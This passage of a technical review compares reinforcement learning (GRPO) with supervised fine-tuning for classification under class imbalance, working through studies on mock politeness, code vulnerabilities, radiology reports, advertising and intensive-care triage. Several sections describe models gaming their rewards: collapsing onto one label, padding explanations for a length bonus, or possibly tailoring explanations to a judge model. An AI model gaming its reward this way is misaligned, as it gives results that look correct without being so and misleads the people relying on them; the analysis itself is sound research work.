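Reinforcement learning can also follow SFT instead of replacing it. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* on mock politeness, in which a speaker hides an insult in polite words. Their questions come from a Chinese historical drama. In most, the model chooses among four readings of a line, and in some, among three kinds of politeness. The main test has 216 questions from episodes the model did not see in training. In the four-option questions, the correct option has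 no fixed meaning, so there is no majority class as there is with readmission.

Applying GRPO directly to Qwen3-8B did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 40%. SFT on 338 worked examples based on an expert's commentary raised it to about 62%, and one round of GRPO then raised it to about 67%. More SFT did not match the gain from GRPO, as accuracy was 62.0% after three passes through the examples and 61.6% after five. The reward in this experiment also gave credit for identifying a mismatch between emotion and wording, and for saying which listeners understood the insult.

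SFT helped partly by teaching the model a format that the checking program could read. When Kang and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the examples with placeholders, SFT still reached about 56% and GRPO added three points. When they kept the reasoning but wrote it as ordinary prose, the program could not read 95% of the answers, and about half the groups had zero variance.

After SFT and GRPO, the model had much less unused ability for GRPO to bring out than repeated sampling suggested. The share of questions it got right at least once in 16 attempts was 31.4 points higher than its accuracy with a single most-likely answer. But random guessing among four options would be right at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time, since $1-(3/4)^{16}\approx 0.99$. When Kang and colleagues counted only success above the guessing rate, the gap shrank to 4.2 points. Further rounds of GRPO alone levelled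 off near 70%.

Their method, CPR-GRPO, responds by going back to the expert examples. Each cycle has three steps:

1. Run one round of GRPO.
2. Sample 16 answers to every training question and compare the success rate with guessing.
3. Run one pass of SFT on the expert examples, repeating some of them.

The third step includes an example four times if the model's most likely answer is wrong but the correct answer appears in its samples clearly more often than chance. It includes an example twice if the correct answer appears in more than half the samples, and all other examples once, even those on which the model is confidently wrong. Every confident error therefore gets a supervised correction even when GRPO has no signal, but the extra repetitions go to errors that the model is already close to fixing.

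After the third step, the model correctly answered 61% of the training questions in the four-copy group, 80% in the two-copy group and 10% of its remaining errors. The remaining errors had also been repeated fewer times, so this comparison alone does not show that they were harder to learn. On the main test, two CPR-GRPO runs scored 71.8% and 74.5%. GRPO alone scored at most 70.4%, nine questions fewer than the better CPR-GRPO run.

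Kang and colleagues also fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B separately on three other labelled datasets, starting each time with SFT. The reward in these runs depended only on whether the class was correct and the format readable. The table gives macro-F1, multiplied by 100 and averaged over three runs.

| Task | SFT | SFT, then GRPO | CPR-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese irony, 7 classes | 32.1 | 38.2 | 40.5 |
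| Dialogue acts, 19 classes, balanced training data | 28.8 | 29.1 | 32.1 |
| Dialogue acts, 19 classes, natural frequencies | 31.6 | 32.5 | 40.0 |
| English irony, 4 classes | 38.8 | 43.2 | 47.3 |

GRPO did not collapse when trained on the dialogue acts at their natural frequencies. Balancing the training data lowered the score for every method, whereas it helped with the squirrel photographs. The second stage used new examples, twice as many as the SFT stage, so part of GRPO's lead may come from training on more labelled data.

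As a fairer test of corrections for confident errors, these experiments also included a version that spread the extra SFT over all the model's errors, with the same number of training tokens as CPR-GRPO. It scored below GRPO alone on three of the four tasks. A label gives the model a signal on every example, but as with the unlearnable mathematics problems, the model may not learn anything useful from it.

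#### Security flaws in code

Li, Yu and Wang (2026) found a larger gain from reinforcement learning in *From SFT to RL*, where they trained Qwen3-4B to find security flaws in C and C++ code. Their training set has 15,594 pieces of code, and each vulnerable piece comes with its repaired version, so the classes are equally common. For SFT, they used reasoning from a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, and kept only responses whose explanations another model judged correct. The SFT and reinforcement learning models therefore both reason before answering.

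The main score is the share of pairs in which the model finds the flaw in the vulnerable version, for the right reason, and does not report it in the repaired one. It was 7.5% before training, 15.0% after SFT and 21.1% after SFT and GRPO. GRPO took about 384 GPU-hours, while all the SFT and preference-training runs together took about 16.

In the winning run, the reward depended on a judge model's score for the explanation as well as on the label. When Li and colleagues rewarded only the correct label, GRPO ended with a lower main score than its SFT starting point. That score also requires the right explanation, so the drop does not prove that the labels became less accurate. Label accuracy and the main score can differ greatly. In a sample of answers from the untrained model, 138 correctly called the code vulnerable, but only 16 of those named a matching type of flaw.

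Another reward paid for naming the right type of flaw, or for correctly calling code safe. The model learned to call nearly everything safe, although half the code was vulnerable. Let $\eta$ be the probability that the code is vulnerable and $p$ the chance of naming the type correctly if it is. Reporting a flaw is correct with probability $\eta p$ and answering "safe" with probability $1-\eta$, so reporting a flaw pays only when

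$$\eta > \frac{1}{1+p}.$$

With $p=0.5$, the model would have to assign a probability of 67% to the code being vulnerable, and with $p=16/138$, as in the sample, 90%. Balanced data cannot prevent collapse when one label is much harder to get right than the other.

Filtering the training data before GRPO also hurt performance. Li and colleagues removed every pair that the SFT model got right in all eight attempts or wrong in all eight. With a reward for the explanation alone, this lowered the main score from 18.8% to 16.0%. EXTC, the readmission system described earlier, filtered at every step and lost little or nothing. A filter applied once discards examples that could become useful later in training. This one also removed some that were useful from the start. If the model finds a flaw in half its attempts but always reports it in the repaired code too, it gets the pair wrong all eight times,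 yet the vulnerable version still gives GRPO a mix of right and wrong answers.

GRPO did much worse without SFT, but its score was also 9% lower after five passes of SFT than after three, apparently because longer SFT left too little variety among the rollouts. The choice of SFT data mattered more than whether GRPO followed. When the larger model saw the answer before writing its reasoning, SFT on that reasoning produced only about a third of the usual score, which was worse than no training.

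#### Findings in radiology reports

Wei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Improves LLM Accuracy and Reasoning in Disease Classification*, trained three models with up to 8 billion parameters to list which of 13 findings a chest X-ray report mentions. Many of the findings are rare, with frequencies in the training data ranging from about 20% to 0.6%. Each model had one pass of SFT on 2,000 reports labelled by GPT-4o, then one pass of GRPO on the same reports.

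GRPO improved micro-F1, which pools the decisions on all findings, in eight of nine combinations of model and test set, but those test sets have only 50 or 100 reports each. On a larger set of 1,000 reports, also labelled by GPT-4o, the score rose from 0.640 to 0.707 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 0.608 to 0.658 for Phi-3. It fell from 0.809 to 0.804 for Llama-3.1-8B, which had by far the best score after SFT.

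The SFT examples left the reasoning section empty, and GRPO restored some of the reasoning, so the two arms differ in more than the reward. Wei and colleagues also did not test a second pass of SFT on the same labels. They trained BioClinicalBERT, a much smaller conventional classifier, directly on the labels. It scored higher than Phi-3 with GRPO and lower than Llama with GRPO on all three radiologist-labelled test sets.

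The reward gave 80% of its weight to the average of precision and recall on each report, and 20% to the format. A model that listed no findings would earn no accuracy reward on a report that contained one. But partial credit does not favour listing doubtful findings. If a report certainly mentions one finding and may mention another, listing both has a higher expected reward only when the second has a probability above 0.5. Rarity probably did little harm because the reports state their findings in words, so a careful reader can usually be nearly certain which are present. There is very little evidence on the rarest findings. Pneumonia appeared in five of the 100 reports in one test set, and Llama found one of the five before GRPO and three after. Qwen found four of six fractures before GRPO and three after.

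### Whether written reasoning helps

*Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?* (Zhu, Su and Liu, 2026) compares training with and without reasoning on photographs of similar classes, such as aircraft models and flower species. The study trained Qwen2-VL-2B on four photographs per class, so no class was rarer than another. The table gives accuracy in percent for training with LoRA.

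| Training | Aircraft | Flowers | Cars | Pets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on labels only | 78.3 | 74.8 | 80.0 | 87.6 |
| SFT on labels with GPT-4o's reasoning | 73.9 | 74.4 | 52.3 | 87.5 |
| GRPO with reasoning | 75.6 | 74.1 | 95.7 | 86.0 |

With LoRA, SFT on labels alone beat GRPO on three of the four datasets, but GRPO had the higher average because of its large lead on the cars dataset. When the researchers updated all the model's weights instead, SFT averaged only 55.6%, against 81.9% for GRPO. A developer who tried only that setting would underestimate how well SFT can do on this task.

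Zhu and colleagues then added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a set length. Accuracy fell on all the datasets as they raised the range from 0–20 characters to 60–80. With a limit of ten characters, which leaves almost no room for reasoning, GRPO scored 78.5% on aircraft and 87.5% on pets, almost the same as SFT on labels alone. This suggests that the reasoning caused much of the earlier difference on these two datasets, although that run also normalised each reward separately.

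Even 80 characters is only a short sentence, so the length experiment does not test extended reasoning. Before training, asking for reasoning lowered average accuracy in all five models that the researchers tested with and without it, but raised accuracy on pets in all five, by 2 to 10 points. Reasoning probably helps more when the evidence is in text that the model can work through, such as code, than when the answer depends on a small visual detail that the model may have missed.

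### Moving the threshold after training

Accuracy depends only on the labels a model chooses, so it doesn't show whether the model's confidence is justified. Yaldiz and colleagues measured both. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with SFT and GRPO, starting both methods from the same model and using 500 examples per task. To calculate expected calibration error (ECE), they sorted answers into bins by confidence, found the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaged the gaps. The table gives accuracy and ECE, both in percent, for classifying prompts as safe or unsafe.

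| Model | Before training | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B | 82.2 / 16.2 | 83.7 / 3.5 | 87.8 / 12.2 |
| 4B | 74.1 / 24.3 | 87.5 / 5.3 | 89.0 / 11.0 |
| 8B | 81.8 / 17.3 | 88.1 / 3.9 | 88.8 / 10.7 |

GRPO was more accurate than SFT, though its lead shrank from 4.1 points for the smallest model to 0.7 for the largest. Its ECE was almost the same as its error rate, as it would be for a model that was nearly 100% confident in every answer. The models were already overconfident before training, and GRPO did not correct this. According to Yaldiz and colleagues, the reasoning settles the answer before the model writes its label, so GRPO has no rollouts with suitably moderate confidence to reinforce. As with accuracy, some of the difference in calibration between GRPO and SFT may come from the reasoning and not from the reward.

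Poorly calibrated probabilities are a problem when the relative harm of misses and false alarms changes, or when the training reward did not reflect it. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, a hospital with calibrated probabilities can recover the detector from the running example by lowering the cutoff to 0.1. But if the model gives nearly every note a probability close to zero, that cutoff flags almost none of them.

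An overconfident model might still rank the notes correctly. If it gave the higher-risk notes 0.01 and the others 0.001, a cutoff of 0.005 would work. But the hospital would need labelled notes to find that cutoff, because it could no longer calculate it from the costs alone. The ranking may also be unstable, since the reasoning in one rollout may favour readmission and end with a probability near 1, while the reasoning in the next favours the opposite and ends near 0. ECE does not measure ranking, so the results of Yaldiz and colleagues do not show how often a usable cutoff exists. A developer who plans to use RLVR is safer deciding on the costs before training.

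### What separates the successes from the failures

The table compares the conditions under which each study applied reinforcement learning. For Kang and colleagues, it covers the irony and dialogue-act experiments.

| Study | RL started from | What earned reward | Compared with SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Original model | Label, format | Behind in 12 of 12 |
| Somayajula and colleagues | Original model | Label, format | Ahead on average, against weak SFT |
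| Yaldiz and colleagues | Original model | Label | Ahead in 11 of 12 |
| Zhu and colleagues | Original model | Label, format | Ahead in 1 of 4 with LoRA |
| Kang and colleagues | SFT model | Label, format | Ahead in 4 of 4 |
| Li and colleagues | SFT model | Label and explanation | Ahead; behind with label only |
| Wei and colleagues | SFT model | Partial credit, format | Ahead in 8 of 9 |

Starting from an SFT model helps because GRPO can then reinforce correct answers that the model already produces. It also tilts the comparison in GRPO's favor, because the second stage adds training. The mock-politeness experiment is the best evidence that extra training doesn't fully explain the gains, since more SFT on the same examples did not help there.

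When both methods started from the original model, the results depended on what the model still had to learn. In the experiments of Yaldiz and colleagues, the models already answered 67% to 92% of the questions correctly, and SFT had only 500 examples to learn from. Zeng and colleagues had thousands of labels for most tasks, and GRPO fell furthest behind on Emotion, where the original models were only 42% to 59% accurate. Rewards seem to work best when the model can already make the necessary distinction but not reliably enough, while direct labels work better when it has to learn how the annotators separated the classes. BBC News does not fit this pattern well, since SFT did better there even though the two Qwen models started above 80% and had only 1,225 training examples.

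None of these studies combines a rare class, a right-or-wrong reward, equal training for both methods and a metric that counts every class equally. The test on dialogue acts at their natural frequencies comes closest, and GRPO scored 0.9 points above SFT in it. The readmission collapse showed that starting from a supervised model does not stop the reward from favouring the majority class when the evidence is weak.

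## Experiments with the reward

If a right-or-wrong reward makes "no" the best answer to every discharge note, the obvious remedy is to give a larger reward for a correct "yes". Researchers tried this with other neural networks several years before the term RLVR existed. With GRPO, the same change has no effect unless the developer also changes how the algorithm calculates advantages.

### Paying more for a rare class

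In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Imbalanced Classification*, Lin, Chen and Qi (2019) treated classification as a guessing game in which an agent sees one training example at a time, names its class and receives a reward. They used deep Q-learning, which trains a network to predict the reward each possible answer will bring. The finished classifier gives the answer with the highest predicted reward.

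On the rare class, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. On the common class, the rewards are $\lambda$ and $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The classifier did best when $\lambda$ equalled the number of rare examples divided by the number of common ones, which would be 1/9 for the discharge notes. With these rewards, the decision threshold is $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. Setting $\lambda$ to the class ratio makes the threshold equal to the base rate, here 0.1, so the best policy is to flag every patient whose risk is above average, as the detector does.

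Another rule pushed the agent further toward the rare class by ending a pass through the data as soon as the agent missed a rare example. A miss could therefore also lose the agent all the rewards from the rest of the pass. It could exploit this rule by answering "yes" whenever it was in doubt, because a false alarm brings only a small penalty and lets the pass continue. Lin and colleagues report that their method identified more rare examples than other corrections for imbalance.

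### How GRPO cancels the extra pay

The class weight affects a Q-network because the network learns to predict the size of each reward. GRPO compares rewards only within a group, and all rollouts in a group share one correct label. If the patient was readmitted, every "yes" in the group receives the higher reward and every "no" receives nothing. The lower reward for a correct "no" occurs only in groups for patients who were not readmitted, so GRPO never compares the two rewards.

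The table compares rewards of 1 and 9 on the earlier readmission note, where two of eight rollouts end in "yes".

| | "Yes" pays 1 | "Yes" pays 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Standard deviation | 0.43 | 3.90 |
| Reward minus mean, "yes" | 0.75 | 6.75 |
| Reward minus mean, "no" | −0.25 | −2.25 |
| GRPO advantage, "yes" | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| GRPO advantage, "no" | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The higher payoff multiplies both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation by nine, so the advantages do not change. Zuo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AdsWorldEngine*, give the general derivation. Suppose that a correct answer earns $H$, a wrong one earns $L$, and $k$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct. Then

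$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{\frac{G-k}{G}(H-L)}{\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}(H-L)}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}}.$$

The gap $H-L$ cancels, which removes any information about how much the mistake matters. Developers can easily overlook this because the average reward in the training log still rises when they raise the payoff.

The weight still has an effect if the developer multiplies the advantage by it after the division, as TARS does, or skips the division. Skipping the division also reduces the influence of hard inputs. Neither change helps with zero-variance groups.

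When the reward has several parts, the weight does not cancel completely. If each rollout can also earn a point for a readable format, raising the reward for a correct label makes the label count for more than the format within the group. But the note still has no more influence on the model than other notes. Once every rollout in the group has the right format, they all earn the same extra point, and the weight cancels completely again.

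### Unequal costs for unwanted advertisements

Zuo and colleagues needed unequal payoffs for a model that decides whether a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot assistant is a suitable place for an advertisement. They considered an unwanted ad worse than a missed opportunity and chose these rewards:

| | Model shows an ad | Model shows none |
|---|---|---|
| Ad suitable | +1 | −1 |
| Ad unsuitable | −2 | +1 |

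The penalty for an unwanted ad is twice the penalty for a missed one, but the best policy depends on the difference in reward between the right and wrong answers to the same conversation. This difference is 2 when an ad is suitable and 3 when it is not, so showing an ad has the higher expected reward when the probability that it is suitable exceeds $3/(2+3)=0.6$. Standard GRPO would scale both differences to the same size and return the threshold to 0.5, so Zuo and colleagues subtract the group's mean reward but do not divide by the standard deviation.

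They trained a 30-billion-parameter model with SFT on 24,000 human-labelled conversations, then with GRPO on 3,000 more. They published only relative changes from a baseline, GPT-5 with a written prompt, but the changes for the SFT and GRPO models together are enough to estimate the underlying rates.

| | Suitable conversations found | Unsuitable conversations given an ad |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with a prompt | 95% | 12% |
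| SFT | 79% | 3% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 95% | 7% |

GRPO made the model show more ads than it did after SFT, both wanted and unwanted, even though unwanted ads were penalized more heavily. The SFT model had become too cautious, and GRPO corrected that. Zuo and colleagues compare the result with GPT-5 and with SFT, but not with a run that used equal penalties or the usual division. Their results therefore support the procedure as a whole but don't show what the unequal penalties contributed.

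A second model, which judges whether an ad is relevant to a conversation, beat GPT-5 by slightly more than the first model did, but was much less accurate than the first. By the same calculation, its balanced accuracy was about 0.60, compared with 0.56 for GPT-5, and it still accepted about 62% of irrelevant ads.

### Rewarding the order of patients

A hospital with limited staff may need to know which patients are at greatest risk more than it needs a label for each one. *TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict death in hospital or the onset of sepsis from intensive-care measurements. Depending on the dataset, 4% to 18% of patients had the outcome.

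Jang and colleagues' version of GRPO omits the division by the standard deviation and multiplies each advantage by 2 for the rare class and by $2/N$ for the common one, where $N$ is the number of common cases per rare case. For the discharge notes, these weights would be 2 and 0.22, giving the 100 readmission notes and the 900 others the same total weight of 200. They also drew every batch in the natural class proportions, so that each contained both classes.

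Ranking patients requires graded scores, but ordinary reasoning pushes a model's scores to the extremes. When a 120-billion-parameter model reasoned before answering, its lowest confidence across 3,228 patients was 0.9998. Jang and colleagues found that the reasoning often ended by stating the answer and gave evidence for only one side. They therefore taught their model to write a case for survival and a case for death, then give a one-token decision without stating a verdict first. The probability of that token is the risk score.

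The format made a large difference even before reinforcement learning. Ranking was measured by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision over all possible cutoffs. On one dataset, SFT without reasoning scored 53.4, SFT with one-sided reasoning 43.1, and SFT with both cases 56.4.

The reward then compares patients with one another. Let $z$ be the log-odds of death after one rollout on a patient who died, and let $\bar z_k$ be the average log-odds for patient $k$ among the survivors $B^-$ in the same batch. The rollout earns

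$$R=-\frac{1}{|B^-|}\sum_{k\in B^-}\max\big(0,\,1-(z-\bar z_k)\big)^2.$$

The score for the patient who died should be at least 1 higher than the score for each survivor, and the reward falls with the square of any shortfall. Suppose that the patient who died has a score of $z=-1$ and the batch contains two survivors with average scores of −3 and −0.5. The patient's score is 2 higher than the first survivor's, so there is no shortfall. It is 0.5 lower than the second survivor's, which is a shortfall of 1.5, so the reward is $-(0+2.25)/2\approx-1.13$. The same formula, with the comparison reversed, gives the reward for a patient who survived.

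This design addresses both failures. A model that gives every patient the same score earns −1 on every rollout, while one that separates the classes can earn 0, so a constant answer is never the best policy if the records contain useful evidence. The training signal is also less likely to vanish, because eight rollouts that all favour survival usually give slightly different log-odds and so earn different rewards.

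However, the reward depends only on the differences between patients' log-odds. Adding the same amount to every patient's log-odds leaves the reward unchanged, so a model could rank patients well while giving meaningless probabilities. Jang and colleagues guard against this by adding a cross-entropy loss on the final token, with a weight of 0.25, so the second stage also learns directly from the labels.

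Across the five datasets, average AUPRC rose from 55.3 after SFT to 57.4 after reinforcement learning, compared with 55.5 for the best conventional model. Average calibration error fell from 0.180 to 0.038. Some of that fall probably came from the change in class mix. The SFT batches contained equal numbers of both classes, which inflates the estimated risk, and the later batches restored most or all of the natural imbalance.

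Jang and colleagues also tried replacing the comparison between patients with a simpler reward, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. AUPRC was 59.6 after SFT, 62.5 with the simpler reward and 64.4 with the comparison. The 1.9-point difference between the two rewards is only suggestive, because scores on this dataset varied by several points between random splits in the main experiments. Jang and colleagues did not test the class weights separately.

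Even the simpler reward does not push the probability of "yes" to zero for every discharge note, as a right-or-wrong reward would. Its average is highest when that probability matches the actual risk, which is also where the average cross-entropy loss is lowest.

### BinaryPPO's reward for confidence

Pandey and Jin (2026), in *BinaryPPO*, also use the model's confidence, but their evidence is much harder to interpret. Their model chooses between two labels without reasoning and earns

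$$r=\kappa\, s\log p,$$

where $p$ is the probability of the answer it gave, $s$ is positive for a correct answer and negative for a wrong one, and $\kappa$ sets the scale. The stated aim is to penalise wrong or uncertain answers.

As printed, the formula does the opposite. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so with $\kappa=1$ a correct answer given with probability 0.9 gets a reward of −0.11, while a wrong answer given with probability 0.1 gets 2.30. The printed training loss also reverses the sign of the PPO term, which would correct this, but its supervised term would then push the model away from the correct labels. The code that produced the results presumably differs from the published equations.

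Qwen2.5-3B reached 80% to 99% accuracy on eight datasets with BinaryPPO, but only 38% to 67% with SFT. The SFT baseline was probably faulty, because it scored about 55% on film reviews, barely better than guessing on an easy task. The BinaryPPO loss also includes cross-entropy on the true labels, so the reward alone cannot explain its advantage. Qwen scored at least 95% on the original causal questions, but exactly 50% on a reconstructed set of them.

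The ablation results are another reason for doubt. Without a term that encourages varied answers, accuracy on the film reviews fell to 7.7% for Qwen and 4.8% for another model, Gemma. Class collapse cannot explain this, because about half the reviews are positive and a constant answer would score about 50%. The models must have chosen the wrong label most of the time or given unreadable answers. A reward with the wrong sign would lead them to choose the wrong label.

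Even a correctly signed reward for confidence can encourage overconfidence. If a model stated its confidence $p$ and received a reward of $p$ for a correct answer and $-p$ for a wrong one, answering "no" on a note with a 30% risk would earn 0.28 on average at a confidence of 0.7, and 0.40 at a confidence of 1. The model would therefore learn to state a confidence of 1 even though it was wrong three times in ten.

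### Using F1 as the reward

Mehta and colleagues used F1 on the faults as the reward for their web-page checker, to avoid rewarding it for answering "clean" every time. This suits their task because each rollout contains 10 to 18 decisions about one page, enough to calculate an F1 score. A discharge note has only one label, so a developer would have to calculate F1 over a batch of notes or ask for labels for several notes in one response.

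F1 sets its own decision threshold. Let $C$ be the number of readmissions that the model has correctly flagged, and let $M$ be the number of flagged notes plus the number of actual readmissions, so that F1 is $2C/M$. Flagging one more note with posterior $\eta$ raises the expected score if

$$\frac{2(C+\eta)}{M+1}>\frac{2C}{M},\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad \eta>\frac{F1}{2}.$$

The detector has an F1 of 0.40 on readmissions, while always answering "no" scores zero. The detector's threshold is half of its F1, or 0.20. The higher-risk notes, at 0.30, are above this threshold, and the low-risk notes, at 0.05, are below it. The detector is therefore the best policy on this evidence, and the developer does not need to choose a payoff ratio.

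If the model cannot tell the notes apart, flagging a random half of them gives an F1 of 0.17, and flagging all of them gives 0.18. A model that has not yet learned to read the evidence therefore earns the most reward by answering "yes" to everything, so an F1 reward can replace collapse onto the majority class with collapse onto the target class. F1 can also be undefined on small sets. If a web page has no faults and the model reports none, F1 is zero divided by zero, and the developer has to decide what reward to give that correct answer.

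### Rewarding the explanation

Developers can also reward the explanation, which lets GRPO distinguish reasoned answers from lucky guesses. Two studies of security flaws in code show that the results depend heavily on which aspect of the explanation is rewarded.

Simoni, Fontana and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection via Group Relative Policy Optimization*, used rules that a program can check. The right verdict earned 4 points. The explanation could earn up to 10, with 4 for following the requested layout, about 5 for length, and 1 for a last step that added something to the answer. A last step that merely repeated the answer lost 2 points. For an explanation of $n$ tokens, the length bonus was

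$$5\,\frac{\log(n+1)}{\log 2001}.$$

The reward was at first the simple average of the verdict score and the explanation score. Under this reward, a wrong verdict after a 2,000-token explanation with full marks earned 5.0 points, more than the 4.0 for a right verdict after a 20-token explanation that ended by only restating the answer. Llama 8B and Qwen2.5-3B both learned the format and called every piece of test code vulnerable, although half of it was safe.

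The rules also made the missing signal hard to notice. If all 12 rollouts in a group give the same verdict, they all get the same verdict score, but their lengths still differ, so GRPO calculates nonzero advantages and trains the model to write longer responses. A developer who counted zero-variance groups would find few of them, even if no group carried any information about the label.

Simoni and colleagues then rescaled both scores within each group and changed their weights during training. The explanation starts with 90% of the weight, but its share drops below 30%, and can fall to 20%, once the model follows the layout reliably. The verdict then has most of the weight. With these changes, Qwen found 73% of the vulnerable code and correctly cleared 61% of the safe code, and its macro-F1 rose from 0.33 to 0.67. The new version also transformed the scores in other ways, so the experiment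 does not show which change prevented the collapse.

Simoni and colleagues used SFT to train Qwen to give the verdict without reasoning, and it flagged 93% of the vulnerable code and 93% of the safe code. SFT can therefore also leave a small model giving almost the same answer for every input when the task is hard.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *VULPO*, had another language model judge the content of the explanation. They had first tried rewarding the correct type of flaw, which led their model to call everything safe, much as in *From SFT to RL*. Their final reward is

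$$R=0.4\,r_{\text{verdict}}+0.2\,r_{\text{place}}+0.4\,r_{\text{cause}},$$

with 0.2 subtracted for a bad format. The verdict scores 1 or −1. The other two scores, for locating the relevant code and explaining the cause, range from 0 to 1 and count only if the verdict is right. A correct verdict with a sound explanation therefore earns 1.0, a correct verdict with a worthless explanation 0.4, and a wrong verdict −0.4. On vulnerable code, a correct verdict has to identify the actual flaw.

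Li and colleagues also omit the division by the standard deviation and multiply the advantages by two weights, one larger for vulnerable code and the other larger for examples on which few rollouts succeed. Their main score is again the share of pairs in which the model judges both the vulnerable and the repaired code correctly.

| Training | Pairs correct | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 15.0% | 28.3 |
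| GRPO with the new reward, no weights | 19.9% | 36.7 |
| With the class weight | 20.6% | 38.5 |
| With the difficulty weight | 20.1% | 37.3 |
| With both weights | 22.6% | 40.1 |

The model did not collapse even without the class weight, and most of the improvement over SFT came before Li and colleagues added either weight. Rewarding the explanation therefore seems to have mattered more than giving extra reward for rare or difficult answers. This fits their other ablation, in which rewarding only the verdict gave the worst and least stable training. Each weight by itself added less than one percentage point, which is too little to be sure of from the published scores.

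The final model still called code safe too often. In 66% of the pairs, it called both the vulnerable and the repaired version safe, down from 80% after SFT. It found only about 28% of the flaws.

A model could exploit this reward by writing explanations that convince the judge without being correct. Li and colleagues checked three candidate judges on 400 answers. GPT-4.1 mini made 59 mistakes, mostly by accepting incorrect reasoning that mentioned roughly the right kind of flaw. They chose GPT-OSS-120B, which made one mistake. To test whether the trained model had tailored its explanations to that judge, they scored it again with an unrelated model, and the share of correct pairs barely changed, from 22.6% to 22.3%.

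### Close wrong answers as options

DiVE-k keeps the right-or-wrong reward but turns the model's most frequent predictions for an image into a multiple-choice question. The wrong options are the classes the model most often confuses with the right one.

Giving the model five options to choose from can restore a missing signal. Random guessing is then right 20% of the time, so 83% of groups of eight answers contain both right and wrong ones, compared with 15% when the model names a species correctly in 2% of its free answers. However, the model is rewarded for more lucky guesses, and it practises choosing from a short list, which it will not have when it identifies the species in a new photograph.

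The class imbalance also remains. The correct letter can be randomised so that always choosing "A" earns no extra reward. But if a common species and a rare lookalike often appear among the same options, the common one will still be correct more often. When the details in a photograph are unclear, choosing the common name is therefore more likely to be rewarded.

### Rewards without correct labels

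With a majority-vote reward, the model answers the same input several times, and each rollout earns a reward if it agrees with the most common answer. This does not require true labels, so the model can train on unlabelled data, but the reward measures agreement rather than accuracy.

Suppose the model answers "yes" in 30% of its rollouts on a discharge note. In groups of eight, "no" wins the vote 81% of the time, "yes" wins 6% of the time, and the rest are ties. Training therefore tends to remove the remaining "yes" answers, whether or not the patient came back. If the model already recognises a rare class in more than half its rollouts, the vote tends to strengthen that class instead.

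Shared parameters can turn this into a collapse across the whole dataset, as in Ding's experiments with a small network. Tracking the reward doesn't reveal the collapse, because agreement rises as the answers become more uniform, and a completely collapsed model earns the maximum reward on every input.

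## Tests on data unlike the training data

A readmission classifier trained at one hospital may be given different data at another. Readmission may be rarer there, or the notes may be scanned pages instead of typed text. The second hospital may also want the model to sort notes into categories that weren't in its training data. A model can work well after one of these changes and fail after another. Most results so far come from test examples that resemble the training data. The tail-class scores in *TARS*, for example, come from new photographs of the same species in the same collection.

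### The same classes at a different base rate

Suppose the second hospital mainly does minor surgery, and only 1% of its patients return within 30 days. If its readmission notes and its other notes each resemble their counterparts in the training data, the detector from the running example still finds 60% of readmissions and flags 140 of every 900 other patients.

| Per 1,000 notes | Base rate 10% | Base rate 1% |
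|---|---|---|
| Readmissions found | 60 of 100 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms | 140 of 900 | 154 of 990 |
| Precision | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Accuracy | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Macro-F1 of always "no" | 0.47 | 0.50 |

Staff who followed up every alarm would contact about 27 patients for each real readmission, compared with three or four at the first hospital. Accuracy still rises slightly, but the detector's macro-F1 falls just below that of a model that always answers "no". Balanced accuracy stays the same because neither class's recall changes.

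The fall in precision follows from the odds that a flagged patient will return:

$$\text{odds after an alarm}=\text{odds before it}\times\frac{\text{recall}}{\text{false-alarm rate}}.$$

The last factor is 3.86 at both hospitals, but the odds before an alarm drop from 1/9 to 1/99.

The best decision boundary moves too. The posterior falls from 0.30 to about 0.04 for the higher-risk notes and from 0.05 to about 0.005 for the low-risk ones. If a correct "yes" is still worth nine times as much as a correct "no", the threshold stays at 0.1 and neither group reaches it. A hospital with calibrated probabilities could divide the odds by 11 and reapply the threshold, but after RLVR it may have to retrain the model.

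Class-balanced training deliberately creates this kind of mismatch, because the model trains at a base rate of 50% and is then used at the natural rate. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, measured the effect in a safety classifier for Taiwanese chatbot users. They fine-tuned Llama-Guard-3-8B, an existing safety model, to read a prompt and write "safe" or "unsafe" without reasoning first. The training was supervised and used LoRA, with no reinforcement learning.

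The main training set had 16,267 prompts, 7.18% of them unsafe, and the balanced set had 2,336. Both contained about 1,170 unsafe prompts, so balancing removed more than 90% of the safe ones. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe. The published rates correspond to the following counts.

| | Natural mix | Balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts found, of 133 | 125 | 128 |
| False alarms, of 532 | 1 | 5 |
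| Precision | 0.992 | 0.962 |
| AUPRC | 0.970 | 0.950 |

The balanced version flagged more prompts, as expected from the threshold argument, but it caught only three more unsafe prompts and raised four more false alarms. The difference would matter more in use, where unsafe prompts are rarer than in the test. At a base rate of 7.18%, the same recall and false-alarm rates give a precision of about 97% for the natural-mix version and 89% for the balanced one. At 1%, they give roughly 83% and 51%. These estimates are very rough because the natural-mix version raised only one false alarm and the balanced version five.

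The balanced version was also trained on far fewer safe prompts, which alone could have caused false alarms. The comparison does show that a model can learn a class that makes up 7% of its data without balancing, at least with supervised training and classes this easy to separate. It cannot show whether a model trained with GRPO would have learned that class too.

### The same classes in new kinds of input

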